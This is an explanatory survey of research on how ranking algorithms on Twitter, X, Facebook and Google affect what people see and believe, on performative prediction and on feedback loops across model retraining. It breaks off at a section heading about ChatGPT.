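A *holdback group* consists of randomly chosen users who do not receive the system or feature under study. When Twitter began ranking its home timeline with machine learning in 2016, it kept a random 1% of accounts on the old timeline, which showed posts from followed accounts, newest first. It also selected a random 4% with the ranked timeline for comparison. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used the two groups to find out which politicians the ranking helped.

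They calculated an *amplification ratio*, which compares how many people a set of tweets reached in each group on a given day. A tweet reached someone if at least half of it stayed on their screen for half a second. If the tweets reached *N<sub>r</sub>* people in the ranked group and *N<sub>c</sub>* in the holdback group, their amplification was

$$a = \left(\frac{N_r + 1}{4N_c + 4} - 1\right) \times 100\%$$

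The 4 corrects for the ranked group being four times as large, and the added constants prevent division by zero. For example, suppose a party's tweets reach 1,000 people in the holdback group and 6,000 in the ranked group. Equal reach would have meant 4,000 people in the ranked group, so the amplification is about 50%.

The study covered 3,634 accounts of legislators in the United States, Japan, the United Kingdom, France, Spain, Canada and Germany, from April to mid-August 2020. Ranking increased the reach of every major party, which isn't a political skew in itself because the ranked timeline could include tweets from accounts a user did not follow. But in every country except Germany, the main right-wing party gained significantly more than the main left-wing one. Amplification was 167% for the Conservatives and 43% for the Liberals in Canada, and 176% for the Conservatives and 112% for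 Labour in the UK. Far-left and far-right parties generally gained less than moderate ones.

When the team compared individual politicians instead of whole parties, they found no significant link between party and amplification. Both results can be true because the ratio is based on the number of distinct people reached, and a party's politicians may reach the same people. Suppose two politicians in a party each reach the same 100 people on a chronological timeline, and ranking doubles each one's reach to 200. If they still share an audience, the party now reaches 200 people and its amplification is 100%. If they now reach entirely different people, the party reaches 400 and its amplification is 300%. The right's advantage may therefore come partly from how its politicians' audiences overlapped, and doesn't necessarily mean that ranking favored a typical right-wing politician.

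Random assignment traces the skew to the ranking system as a whole, but can't separate the system's predictions from the rules that Twitter applied to them. If right-wing users retweeted their politicians more eagerly, accurate predictions could have produced the same skew. Huszár and colleagues did not identify the mechanism. Holdback users also still received algorithmic search results, trends and suggestions of accounts to follow, so the experiment measured the effect of the ranked timeline, not of Twitter's algorithms in general.

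### Switching X's algorithm on and off

The Twitter study measured what people saw under the company's previous owners. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) tested how ranking affected people's opinions after Elon Musk had bought the platform. In 2023, users could choose between a ranked feed and a chronological one, so the researchers could run the experiment without X's help. They paid people to stay on one of the two feeds, chosen at random, for about seven weeks that summer, and 4,965 US users completed the study.

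Before the experiment began, 76% of participants used the ranked feed and 24% the chronological one. The team could therefore measure the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been doing without it, and of switching it off for people who were used to it. The table shows both effects in standard deviations, compared with similar users who kept their old feed. Affective polarization means liking one's own party's supporters and disliking the other side's.

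| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
| All policy and news attitudes combined | +0.12 | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00 | 0.00 |

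Switching on had a statistically significant effect on every outcome except partisanship and polarization, while switching off had no significant effect on any. If switching off had undone what switching on did, combined attitudes would have moved by about −0.12. The estimate was +0.02, based on more than 3,500 people, with a margin of error from about −0.03 to +0.06, which rules out a reversal of that size.

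The content of the feeds may explain this. Several hundred participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their ranked and chronological feeds. The ranked feed contained 58% fewer posts from news organizations and 27% more from political activists than the chronological one. It also contained about 20% more conservative posts and 3% more liberal posts. People who were switched to the ranked feed began to follow more conservative activists. People who were switched to the chronological feed kept following the same accounts, so their feed still reflected choices they had made while the algorithm was running.

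The list of accounts a person follows can partly reflect the algorithm's earlier influence, as can the viewing histories that bots copied on YouTube. Random assignment can't remove that influence, because people in both groups start the experiment with the lists they already have. An experimenter who had only switched the algorithm off would have found no change in attitudes and might have overlooked this earlier effect, attributing any political lean to the users.

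Another possible explanation is that the two groups differed from the start. The people who started on the chronological feed had chosen it, and they were older, whiter and more educated than the rest. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted the groups to make them similar and got similar results, but they acknowledge that the groups could still differ in personality. Random assignment makes comparisons fair only within each group. Turning the algorithmic feed on and later off for the same people would better test whether the effect lasts.

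About 85% of participants said they had mostly or always used the feed they were assigned. The team compared people by assigned feed, whether or not they used it, which slightly dilutes the measured effects but preserves the randomization. The effects appeared to come from Republicans and independents, with little change among Democrats, though the sample was too small to be sure. If so, the change in opinion depended on both the feed and the person reading it.

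### Clicks and considered preferences

A company could defend engagement ranking, and attribute the skew to users, by saying that it gives people what they want. "Want" could refer to a *revealed preference*, which someone's behavior implies, or a *stated preference*, which they report when asked. A system that counts replies would treat a furious reply as a preference for infuriating posts, even if the person would rather not have seen the post.

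*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) compared Twitter's engagement ranking with a chronological feed. In February 2023, the researchers collected the first ten tweets that the ranking had chosen for each of 806 users, along with the ten newest tweets from accounts the same person followed. Participants read both sets in random order and said, for each tweet, how it made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The study didn't need to randomly assign people to different feeds, because each person supplied both timelines and the users were therefore the same for both.

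Tweets in the engagement timeline expressed more anger than those in the chronological timeline (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility toward the reader's political opponents or allies (by 0.24). They also made readers feel worse about their political opponents. Readers wanted the engagement timeline's tweets slightly more overall (by 0.06 standard deviations) but wanted its political tweets less (by 0.18).

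The team then built a third timeline from the ten tweets that each person said they most wanted to see. It was less angry and less partisan than the engagement timeline, which suggests that part of the skew came from the decision to rank by engagement rather than by stated preference. But the drop in hostility came almost entirely from removing attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common, so the two ways of ranking gave similar results on this point.

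The stated-preference timeline is only a rough guide to what a real one would contain. Milli and colleagues could choose from only about 20 tweets per person, half of which Twitter had already selected for engagement, whereas a platform could choose from thousands, perhaps including civil posts from the other side that people would be glad to read. People may also give survey answers that make them look more high-minded than they are, although these respondents said they liked attacks on their opponents, which suggests they weren't trying hard to look good.

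### A comparison feed that changed during the study

Meta and outside academics ran the best-known feed experiments on Facebook and Instagram around the 2020 US election. In *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved a random group of consenting users to chronological feeds for three months. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and, on Facebook, less uncivil content. Their polarization, political knowledge and other key attitudes did not change significantly.

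The chronological feed also contained more content from untrustworthy sources. *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies* (Iyer, 2023) reports that on Facebook, the share of such content was more than two-thirds higher than in the ranked feed. Equivalently, the ranked feed's share was 40.9% lower, which makes Facebook's algorithm look like a protection against misinformation.

But Meta had introduced 63 emergency changes, which it called "break-glass" measures, to slow the spread of false claims about the election. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) pointed out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that some of these changes altered the ranked feed that served as the control. Using a separate set of Facebook data, they found that the share of news views that went to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24% after the election.

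If the chronological feed's share of untrustworthy content is scaled to 100, the ranked feed's share is about 59, or 41% lower. If the emergency measures had cut the ranked feed's share by 24%, it would have been about 78 without them (59 / 0.76), or 22% lower than the chronological feed's. On these rough figures, Facebook's normal algorithm still reduced untrustworthy content, but only about half as much as the experiment suggested.

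The two figures aren't fully comparable. Bagchi and colleagues counted links to news outlets with poor ratings for accuracy, while Guess and colleagues counted all posts from users with two or more reports against them. The experiment also began six weeks before the election, and a surge of false claims afterward may have hidden part of the measures' effect. The emergency feed also changed over time. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes a leaked congressional memo that lists twelve of the measures. Meta withdrew its demotion of posts with keywords about voter fraud on November 30 and restored it after the Capitol riot of January 6. The experiment ran until December 23, so the control group's feed changed at least once more during it.

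Guess and colleagues stand by their process and results, Jackson reports, and say they had warned that the findings were less simple than Meta made them sound. They also wrote in the original paper that a different ranking system might have given different results. This is a reasonable defense of the experiment, because the emergency changes didn't affect the random assignment. The experiment correctly compared a chronological feed with the feed Facebook was running that autumn. It is a mistake to read it as a comparison with Facebook's normal algorithm, but readers who didn't know about the changes could hardly avoid doing so. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, told the editor of *Science* that Facebook had announced the changes publicly but that the researchers had not discussed them widely, according to Courthouse News.

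The critique concerns what people saw more than what they believed. Gauthier and colleagues propose a different possible explanation for the absence of any effect on attitudes, which is that the Facebook experiment only switched the algorithm off, so participants kept the friends and pages they had collected while it was on. *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing* reports a parallel experiment that cut what 23,377 users saw from politically like-minded sources by about a third and found no measurable effect on eight attitudes. This result makes it less likely that the chronological feed left attitudes unchanged merely because it was the wrong kind of intervention, but both experiments ran at the same time on the same platform.

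### What other people's feeds do

An experiment on a small group leaves everyone else on the ranked feed. Their reactions decide what the control group's friends share, and authors write for the audience that ranking gives them. Let *y(a, b)* be the hostile share of what a user sees when their own feed is *a* and everyone else's is *b*. A holdback experiment estimates

$$y(\text{ranked}, \text{ranked}) - y(\text{chronological}, \text{ranked})$$

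The total effect of ranking on the platform is instead

$$y(\text{ranked}, \text{ranked}) - y(\text{chronological}, \text{chronological})$$

Suppose 10% of posts in feeds would be hostile if no feeds were ranked. Ranking rewards hostile posts, so people write and share more of them, and the proportion of hostile posts rises to 15% in chronological feeds and 20% in ranked ones. An experiment comparing the two feeds would find an effect of 5 percentage points, although ranking raised hostility in ranked feeds by 10. Huszár and colleagues expected such spillover to make their estimates too small. Experimenters can reduce it by assigning whole clusters of friends, or whole countries, to the same feed, but authors with a worldwide audience may still adapt to the type of feed most of their readers see.

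The chronological feed is also a product of choices, and it favors accounts that post often. News organizations supplied 27% of the posts in the chronological feeds that Gauthier and colleagues collected and 11% in the ranked ones. X's algorithm showed less news than a chronological feed would have, but the chronological feed may give outlets that post all day more room than their followers would choose.

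### Re-ranking feeds with a browser extension

*Reranking Social Media Feeds* (2024), a practical guide, explains how outside researchers can change a feed in ways the platform's settings don't allow, without the platform's cooperation. Participants install a browser extension that intercepts posts before they appear on screen and sends them to the researchers' server, where a model scores them. The extension then displays the posts in a new order. Researchers can therefore change one kind of content and leave the rest of the feed alone, whereas switching to a chronological feed changes the whole feed.

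Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, ran two randomized experiments on X in the summer of 2024. A language model checked political posts for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and flagged posts with at least four of them. In one experiment, a browser extension moved flagged posts far down the feed. In the other, it inserted extra flagged posts from other participants' feeds. Each experiment had its own control group. The study ran for three days without changes to the feeds and seven with them, and 1,256 people completed it.

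On a scale from 0 to 100 degrees, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt 2.1 degrees warmer toward the other party than their control group, and people who saw more felt 2.5 degrees colder than theirs. The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because both margins of error extend nearly to zero. The changes in exposure also differed greatly, since one group saw 91% fewer flagged posts than its controls and the other only 23% more. While using the feed, people who saw fewer flagged posts felt less angry and sad, and people who saw more felt angrier and sadder, but the team found no significant difference in emotions afterward.

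These results show that hostile posts in a feed can make people feel more negatively toward the other party, but not how many of those posts are there because of X's algorithm. Piccardi and colleagues suspect that the algorithm amplifies them, because political posts got more engagement than other posts. But flagged posts got no more engagement than other political posts, so this argument supports amplification of politics in general. Milli and colleagues' comparison of timelines is better evidence that engagement ranking favors hostility. The extension also changed people's feelings toward the other party, while X's own algorithm did not in the experiment by Gauthier and colleagues. This may be because X's algorithm adds entertainment along with politics, while the extension targeted only the posts most likely to divide people.

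A much larger extension experiment ran for six months around the 2024 election. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, assigned 9,386 people either to a control group or to one of five new rankings, which changed their Facebook, X and Reddit feeds at the same time. Some rankings promoted posts that showed curiosity or compassion, and another added news from reputable outlets. Taken together, the new rankings reduced affective polarization by 0.027 standard deviations and narrowed the gap between people's warmth toward their own party and toward the other by 1.5 degrees, partly because people felt cooler toward their own party. The effect is small, and affective polarization was one of ten main outcomes the team tested, three of which changed significantly.

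Extensions have limits that a platform's own experiments do not. This one worked only on desktop computers, although most people use social media on their phones. It could rearrange only the top 30 to 50 posts each platform sent, plus any the researchers added. It also didn't change other people's feeds, so the experiment couldn't measure what would happen if people began writing posts to suit a different ranking. For all these reasons, Stray and colleagues expect that a platform-wide change would reduce polarization more, but they can't confirm this with their data.

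Their results for time spent bear on the claim that a skewed feed simply reflects demand. The new rankings reduced active time by 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.20 on Reddit, as one would expect if those platforms already ranked posts to hold attention. On X, active time rose by 0.32 minutes a day. X's existing ranking therefore didn't maximize the time that at least these desktop users spent there, and the company could have changed it without reducing that time. But across the three platforms, people with the new rankings reported slightly worse experiences than the control group, so users who spent longer on X may not have liked it more.

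## Testing whether the system's outputs change its users

When a bank predicts that an applicant is likely to default, it charges a higher interest rate, and the higher payments make default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (*Performative Prediction*, 2020) call such predictions *performative* because they influence the outcome they forecast. A recommender's predictions can also be performative, since putting a video at the top of someone's feed because they are predicted to like it makes them more likely to watch it. The feed experiments measured changes in people over weeks or months. The theory of performative prediction describes where such changes lead when a company keeps retraining its model on data from the people the model has changed.

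### Predictions that change their own data

Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from a fixed source, whichever model is running. Perdomo and colleagues replace that source with a *distribution map*, written $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$, which gives the data people produce while a model with parameters *θ* is in use. The model's *performative risk* is its average error on those data:

$$\mathrm{PR}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

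Here *Z* is one person's features and outcome, and the loss *ℓ* measures how wrong the model's prediction is for that person. The parameters appear twice because changing the model changes both its predictions and the people it makes predictions about.

There are then two ways for a model to be the best one. A model is *performatively optimal* if it has the lowest performative risk, with every candidate judged on the data that it would itself bring about. It is *performatively stable* if no other model does better on the data that this one has already brought about:

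$$\theta_{PO} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta)}\, \ell(Z; \theta), \qquad \theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta} \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\, \ell(Z; \theta)$$

A company that retrains a stable model on its latest data gets the same model back.

### A loop that an accuracy check misses

Suppose a video site predicts how many minutes of political video its users will watch each day, and fills their feeds accordingly. On average, users watch 10 minutes plus half of the site's latest prediction. Each new version of the model predicts the average in the latest data. If the first version predicts 0, users watch 10 minutes, so the second version predicts 10. Users then watch 15 minutes, the third version predicts 15, and the fourth predicts 17.5. The predictions approach 20, where they would stop changing because 10 plus half of 20 is 20.

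At that point the model's predictions match what people watch, so an auditor who compares the two will find no error. Half of the 20 minutes of politics that users watch each day comes from the feedback loop, but the auditor may attribute all of it to their preferences. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in a survey also called *Performative Prediction*, compare stable points to echo chambers because the data a stable model produces never give a reason to change it.

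The extra 10 minutes come from two kinds of loop. If the site had stopped retraining at the version that predicted 10 minutes, users would have settled at 15. So 5 of the extra minutes come from users responding to a single model, and the other 5 come from retraining.

In general, if users would watch *b* minutes without any response to the predictions, and each predicted minute adds *e* minutes of viewing, the process settles at

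$$b\,(1 + e + e^2 + \dots) = \frac{b}{1 - e}$$

provided that *e* lies between −1 and 1. A response of 0.5 doubles the original level, and a response of 0.9 multiplies it by ten. The share of the final level that comes from the loop is simply *e*, so an auditor who can measure the response knows how much of the level to attribute to it. The factor also magnifies faults in the model. If every version adds one minute to the average it sees, the predictions settle at 22 and viewing at 21. The accuracy check then finds an error of one minute, although the prediction has risen by two.

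Users' responses to predictions are rarely linear. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount an argument from 1954, when the economist Herbert Simon and others asked whether a published election forecast could still come true if voters reacted to it. If their reaction varies continuously with the forecast, at least one forecast must come true. There may be several such forecasts, so two sites with identical users and training methods could settle at different levels because they started from different predictions.

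Accuracy can mislead in medicine too. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2026) describes a model that predicts which patients will return to hospital soon after discharge. If the hospital uses a prediction to follow up with a high-risk patient and prevents the return, the prediction looks wrong even though it helped. The paper also describes a model that predicts death. If its prediction leads doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment and the patient dies, the prediction looks right, even if treatment would have saved the patient.

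### When retraining settles

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}$$

The sensitivity *ε* limits how far the data can move when the model's parameters change by one unit. The curvature *γ* describes how steeply the loss rises away from its minimum. The higher it is, the less the best model moves when the data change. The smoothness *β* limits how much a change in the data can change the slope of the loss. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance to the stable point by at most *εβ/γ*. In the video example, with squared error as the loss, *γ* and *β* are equal and *ε* is 0.5, so the distance halves each round, from 20 to 10 to 5 to 2.5.

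If users react too strongly or too abruptly to a system's outputs, the system may never settle, however often it is retrained. Suppose drivers avoid a road whenever an app puts the chance of a jam at 50% or more, and crowd onto it otherwise. When the app forecasts no jam, drivers crowd onto the road and cause one. The next version, trained on that jam, forecasts another, which keeps drivers away, so the forecasts alternate indefinitely.

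*The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) weakens the conditions by showing that a broad class of learning algorithms converges to stability no matter how people respond. The class includes any algorithm whose average loss over time is nearly as low as that of the best single model in hindsight. The stable solution may be a random mixture of models. In the road example, such a mixture would switch at random between forecasts just below 50% and just above it. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) looks for ways to reach a stable mixture without releasing many versions. If these results carry over to commercial systems, more of them will settle at points where an accuracy check doesn't reveal whether the outputs change users.

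### Learning and steering

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner explain that a company can lower its performative risk in two ways. It can *learn*, by fitting its model to people as they are now, or *steer*, by changing people so that they are easier to predict.

A coin-flip example from Perdomo and colleagues shows the difference, with numbers and a setting added here. A site has two equally large groups of users. Without the site's predictions, 70% of the first group and 30% of the second would watch a football clip. The predictions push each group's rate further from 50%, by a quarter of the distance between that group's prediction and 50%. With repeated retraining, the predictions settle at about 77% and 23%, and both are accurate.

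The performatively optimal model instead predicts 90% and 10%, which moves the actual rates to 80% and 20%. Its predictions are off by 10 points for everyone, but its average squared error is lower (0.170 versus 0.179) because the people in each group now behave more alike. Ordinary retraining would not find this model, since it treats the latest data as given. But live tests score each version on the users that version has influenced, so a company might find the model through them without intending to make users more predictable.

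### What logged predictions can identify

To measure the response, an analyst has to separate the effect of a prediction from the effect of the traits behind it. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, study when ordinary logs allow this. They want to know the average outcome for a person with features *x* if the system were made to predict *ŷ*:

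$$\mathcal{M}_Y(x, \hat{y}) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,Y \mid X = x,\ \mathrm{do}(\hat{Y} = \hat{y})\,\right]$$

The "do" means that someone sets the prediction from outside instead of letting the model choose it.

Suppose *x* is the number of political videos someone watched last week, the site always predicts 2*x* for this week, and people watch 3*x* on average. They might watch 3*x* whatever the site predicts, or they might watch *x* on their own and another 2*x* because of the prediction. Both explanations fit the log, but if the site predicted zero, people would watch 3*x* under the first and *x* under the second. More data of the same kind won't help, because everyone with the same *x* gets the same prediction. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that this problem arises whenever the prediction is a fixed function of the features, unless the analyst can make further assumptions about how the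 features and the prediction affect the outcome.

The log must at least contain the predictions, as well as the features and outcomes. After that, several things can break the tie:

- **Random noise in the predictions.** Some systems add noise to protect privacy. Two people with the same features then receive different predictions, and the analyst can compare them. If the noise is small, the comparison covers only small changes to the model.
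- **Discontinuities.** Many systems turn a continuous score into a category, such as "high risk". People just above and just below the cutoff are nearly alike but get different predictions, so a jump in outcomes at the cutoff is evidence of an effect. To extend the result to people far from the cutoff, the analyst has to assume that the effects of the features and the prediction simply add up.
- **A model more complicated than the behavior.** If the site predicted 2*x* + *x*² and people's own habits followed a straight line, any curve in the outcomes would have to come from the predictions. The difficulty is knowing that people's habits follow a straight line.
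- **Noise in the features.** Two students of equal ability can get different test scores, and therefore different predictions of how they will do at college. This helps only if the analyst knows enough about the errors in the scores.

The randomness in a chatbot's replies already supplies some of the first kind of noise. A company could generate two replies to the same message, send one at random and record both. It could then compare what users did after the more flattering reply with what they did after the less flattering one.

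Mendler-Dünner and colleagues tested their conditions on census data with simulated responses. Giving a second model the logged prediction as an extra input improved its forecasts of outcomes under a new system when at least one condition held, but worsened them when none did. Their analysis also assumes that predictions change outcomes but not features. On a video site, what people watch this week becomes a feature next week, so the method measures only one pass through the feedback loop at a time.

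### Assigning predictions at random

*Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes creating the random variation on purpose. For each case, the tester ignores the features, randomly assigns a prediction of 0 or 1 with equal probability, lets people act on it and records what happens. A chi-squared test then shows whether outcomes differ between the two groups by more than chance would explain. Using a real model's predictions would not work, because a good model gives different predictions to people who already differ. The random test needs no trained model, so a company can run it while still collecting data.

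If the outcome occurs at rate *α*<sub>0</sub> after one prediction and *α*<sub>1</sub> after the other, Gower-Winter and Krempl estimate the number of cases needed in each group as

$$N = \chi^2_\delta\, \frac{2\,\bar{\alpha}\,(1 - \bar{\alpha})}{(\alpha_1 - \alpha_0)^2}$$

where $\bar{\alpha}$ is the average of the two rates and $\chi^2_\delta$ is the cutoff for statistical significance, 3.841 at the 5% level. They present this as the minimum for reliable detection, but it is too small for that. The formula gives the sample at which a typical result lands exactly on the cutoff. Actual results scatter around the typical one, and about half of them fall short, so a test of this size misses a real effect about half the time. To detect the effect 80% of the time, a common standard, the tester needs about twice as many cases.

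| Outcome rates | Cases per group by the formula (about 50% power) | Cases per group for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30% and 35% | 674 | about 1,380 |
| 30% and 50% | 46 | about 94 |

The shortfall matters most when a test finds no significant difference. A company that got this result with 674 cases per group could not rule out a 5-point effect.

Gower-Winter and Krempl also tried the test on records from ZOZOTOWN, a Japanese fashion site that had placed some recommended items at random. They treated the item's position, left or right, as the prediction and a click as the outcome. Position had a significant effect in the men's section (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). The men's effect was tiny, and the test detected it in only 52% of random samples of 100,000 records. The two results don't show that men and women respond differently, which would require testing the difference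 directly.

The test can also return a null result when a prediction encourages half the users and discourages the other half by the same amount, because the overall rates still match. Gower-Winter and Krempl acknowledge this and say that their test can show that predictions affect outcomes but can't show that they don't. Outcomes that take months to appear or are recorded wrongly cause further errors.

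Whether it is ethical to randomize predictions depends on how people use them. In lending, random predictions would mean random interest rates, and Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that regulation currently prevents lenders from setting rates this way. Assigning hospital patients a random forecast of death would be indefensible if doctors used it to decide on treatment. Showing shirts in a random order on a web page harms almost nobody. Between these extremes, a tester can randomize only the borderline cases, where the evidence barely favors one prediction over the other. Nobody then gets a prediction that the evidence clearly contradicts, but the tester learns little about people far from the border.

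Refusing to test also has drawbacks, because a deployed model that changes outcomes does so for everyone, leaving no comparison group to reveal the change. Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that it may be wrong to deploy a predictive model at all when its effect may be subtle, random tests would be unethical, and no other method can detect the effect.

### How far a platform can move people

The strength of the response depends partly on who makes the prediction. A traffic app with millions of users can fill a side street, while one with a hundred users can't. *Performative power* measures this ability. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024), in *An engine not a camera*, define it for a search engine as

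$$\mathrm{PP} = \max_{a}\ \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\,\bigl| z_i(a) - z_i(a_0) \bigr|$$

Here *a*<sub>0</sub> is the current arrangement of a results page, *a* is any arrangement in a chosen set of alternatives, and *n* is the number of searches. The outcome *z<sub>i</sub>*(*a*) is 1 if the user clicks a particular result after search *i* under arrangement *a*, and 0 otherwise. The formula gives the average change per search under the alternative that would change behavior most. The set of alternatives matters because a platform could change behavior enormously by showing blank pages, and measuring that change wouldn't help an investigator.

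The experiment grew out of an antitrust case in which the European Commission fined Google's parent company €2.42 billion in 2017 for favoring Google's own shopping service in search results. Part of the dispute was how many clicks a website loses when Google moves it down the page. The researchers had no access to Google's ranking system, so they built a browser extension that rearranged the page before the user saw it. For each new search, the extension randomly chose to leave the results alone, swap two of them, hide the ads and shopping boxes, or both hide and swap. This took about 40 milliseconds, too short a delay for people to notice. The extension recorded which position people clicked, but not what they had searched for.

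Between September 2023 and January 2024, 85 people produced 56,971 clicks, of which the team analyzed 45,625. Google's first result normally got 43% of clicks. When the extension swapped it with the second result, it got 24%. When it swapped places with the third, it lost more than half its clicks. Ads and shopping boxes drew away more, as the team found in the 3.2% of cases where Google would normally show a shopping box:

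| Change to the page | Clicks lost by the first result |
|---|---|
| Adding the shopping box | 23% |
| Adding the box and ads | 44% |
| Adding the box and moving the result down one place | 53% |
| Adding the box and ads and moving the result down one place | 66% |

Under every arrangement, the result shown first got the most clicks on average. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that all these rankings are close to performatively stable. If a search engine ranked pages by raw clicks, the clicks would therefore support whatever order it already used, and an analyst with only the click log might mistake that order for the users' preference. But preference, or at least relevance, also mattered, since Google's original first result got more clicks in the top position than the other results did when the extension moved them there.

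The team used a hypothetical case to estimate the effect on a competitor's business. Suppose 80% of a shopping site's visitors come from Google, and 70% of those arrive when the site is one of the top two results. If changes to the results page can divert about 53% of these clicks (the 66% above, reduced by a fifth to be cautious), Google could redirect about 30% of the site's traffic.

The researchers recruited participants personally or by email, so the exact percentages may not hold for everyone. The Commission had found a similar effect for a two-place drop in the UK, which suggests that the main result isn't limited to this group. The evidence on Bing is much weaker because it comes from only about 600 searches. The experiment also measured only immediate clicks. If Google permanently put worse results first, people might learn to trust the top position less, and the position's effect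 on clicks would shrink.

The team tried only a few modest rearrangements, so its figures are a lower bound, and a small figure would not prove that a platform is unable to steer people. A large figure shows that the platform could have produced a skew among its users. To attribute the skew to the platform, an investigator would still need to know what the platform changed and whether the skew followed.

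### Evidence without a new experiment

When analysts aren't allowed to randomize predictions, they have to rely on variation that already exists. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe an evaluation of Wisconsin's early warning system, which predicts which students will drop out of high school. If the system works, its warnings should partly prevent the outcome they predict, so a student with a warning should be less likely to drop out than a similar student without one. The evaluation used logged predictions to look for that effect. Other researchers have used cutoffs in ad auctions to measure how an ad's position affects clicks. A newer approach uses ideas from control theory to estimate how people respond to a platform from their repeated interactions with it.

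Another approach is to monitor a deployed model for signs that it is changing its own data. One method compares the share of true cases that a model catches before and after deployment. Gower-Winter and Krempl rebuilt this method from its published description and found it less consistent than their random test, which also needed only a tenth of the data. The method's main weakness is that data also change for reasons unrelated to the model. For example, the average age of a hospital's patients can rise whether or not the hospital uses a model, and a before-and-after comparison can make that look like an effect of the predictions. *Identifying Predictions That Influence the Future* (2024) addresses this problem in continuous streams of data, with the aim of distinguishing drift caused by a model's own predictions from other drift.

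Companies also tend to study the users they already have, who may be the people their system has changed most. *Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) examines how far results from such a sample apply to everyone else. In the worst case, the sample behaves as the model predicts while the wider population does the opposite. In one example, a job center in Bavaria sends people to training if a model predicts long-term unemployment. The training helps some of them find work, so the center's later records reflect the effects of the predictions, and a model trained on those records may do badly in the rest of Germany.

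Rodemann and colleagues prove limits on how large the resulting error can be, without assuming much about why people respond. The limits loosen as the predictions change the behavior of a larger share of people, so influencing a population trades off against learning about it. A company can sometimes observe this share directly. For example, a company testing a new navigation model in San Francisco could count how many drivers changed their route because of its predictions, and use that to estimate the share across the whole Bay Area.

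## Tracing a skew through feedback and retraining

When a company retrains a model on data from people its system has already influenced, a skew can carry over from one version to the next. The new weights then produce the skew by themselves, even if it began with an old system prompt, an old reward signal or an earlier group of users. An investigator has to trace the skew back through the versions to find its origin.

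### Five kinds of loop

Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023), in *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, sort feedback loops by what a system's decision changes:

- *Sampling loop:* who uses the system. People with foreign accents give up on a voice assistant that misunderstands them.
- *Individual loop:* the person. A news feed shifts its readers' opinions.
- *Feature loop:* what the system records about the person, whether or not the person has changed. Viewing time depends on what a site recommended.
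- *Outcome loop:* the result that the system was predicting, as with the bank that charges risky borrowers more.
- *Model loop:* which examples enter the training data. A lender learns about repayment only from people who got loans.

Outcome and model loops leave traces across versions because both feed results back into the data a company uses to train or test its next model. Sampling, individual and feature loops can run entirely during use, and they affect the next model only if the company trains on what they have changed. For example, a voice assistant trained on data from the people who kept using it may get even worse at the accents of those who left.

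A feedback loop can worsen a skew or correct it, so finding a loop isn't enough to show that it caused the skew. In one of Pagan and colleagues' simulations, a sampling loop cut a group from 504 of a recommender's 1,000 users to 89. In another, a feature loop corrected an error because new clicks gradually replaced records that had understated one group's interest.

Few researchers have tested remedies over several rounds of training. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy for bias over repeated retraining or on live users. Of those, 13 measured only performance, not fairness.

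### How a small difference becomes a large one

Predictive policing is the classic example of a model loop. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models an officer who patrols two areas. Each day the officer picks an area at random, with odds weighted by the crimes recorded in each, and adds any crime they discover to the records. If visits turn up a crime 10% of the time in area A and 11% of the time in area B, the officer eventually goes to B practically every day, even if nobody in either area changes their behavior. An analyst who had only the records would conclude that almost all crime happens in B. If the two areas have equal crime rates, the long-run split depends on the starting records and on luck, so an analyst could never tell from the data that the areas are alike.

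Residents' crime reports don't depend on where the officer went. Ensign and colleagues show that such reports weaken the feedback loop but don't remove it. Even a modest amount of this outside data makes a large difference. By their formula, if reports carry a tenth of the weight in the records, area A gets about 38% of the visits, though it has 48% of the crime. If reports carry half the weight, it gets 46%.

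A generative model can be retrained on its own writing. *Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies how this can amplify a dataset's biases. A well-documented commercial case involves goblins.

### The goblins in ChatGPT

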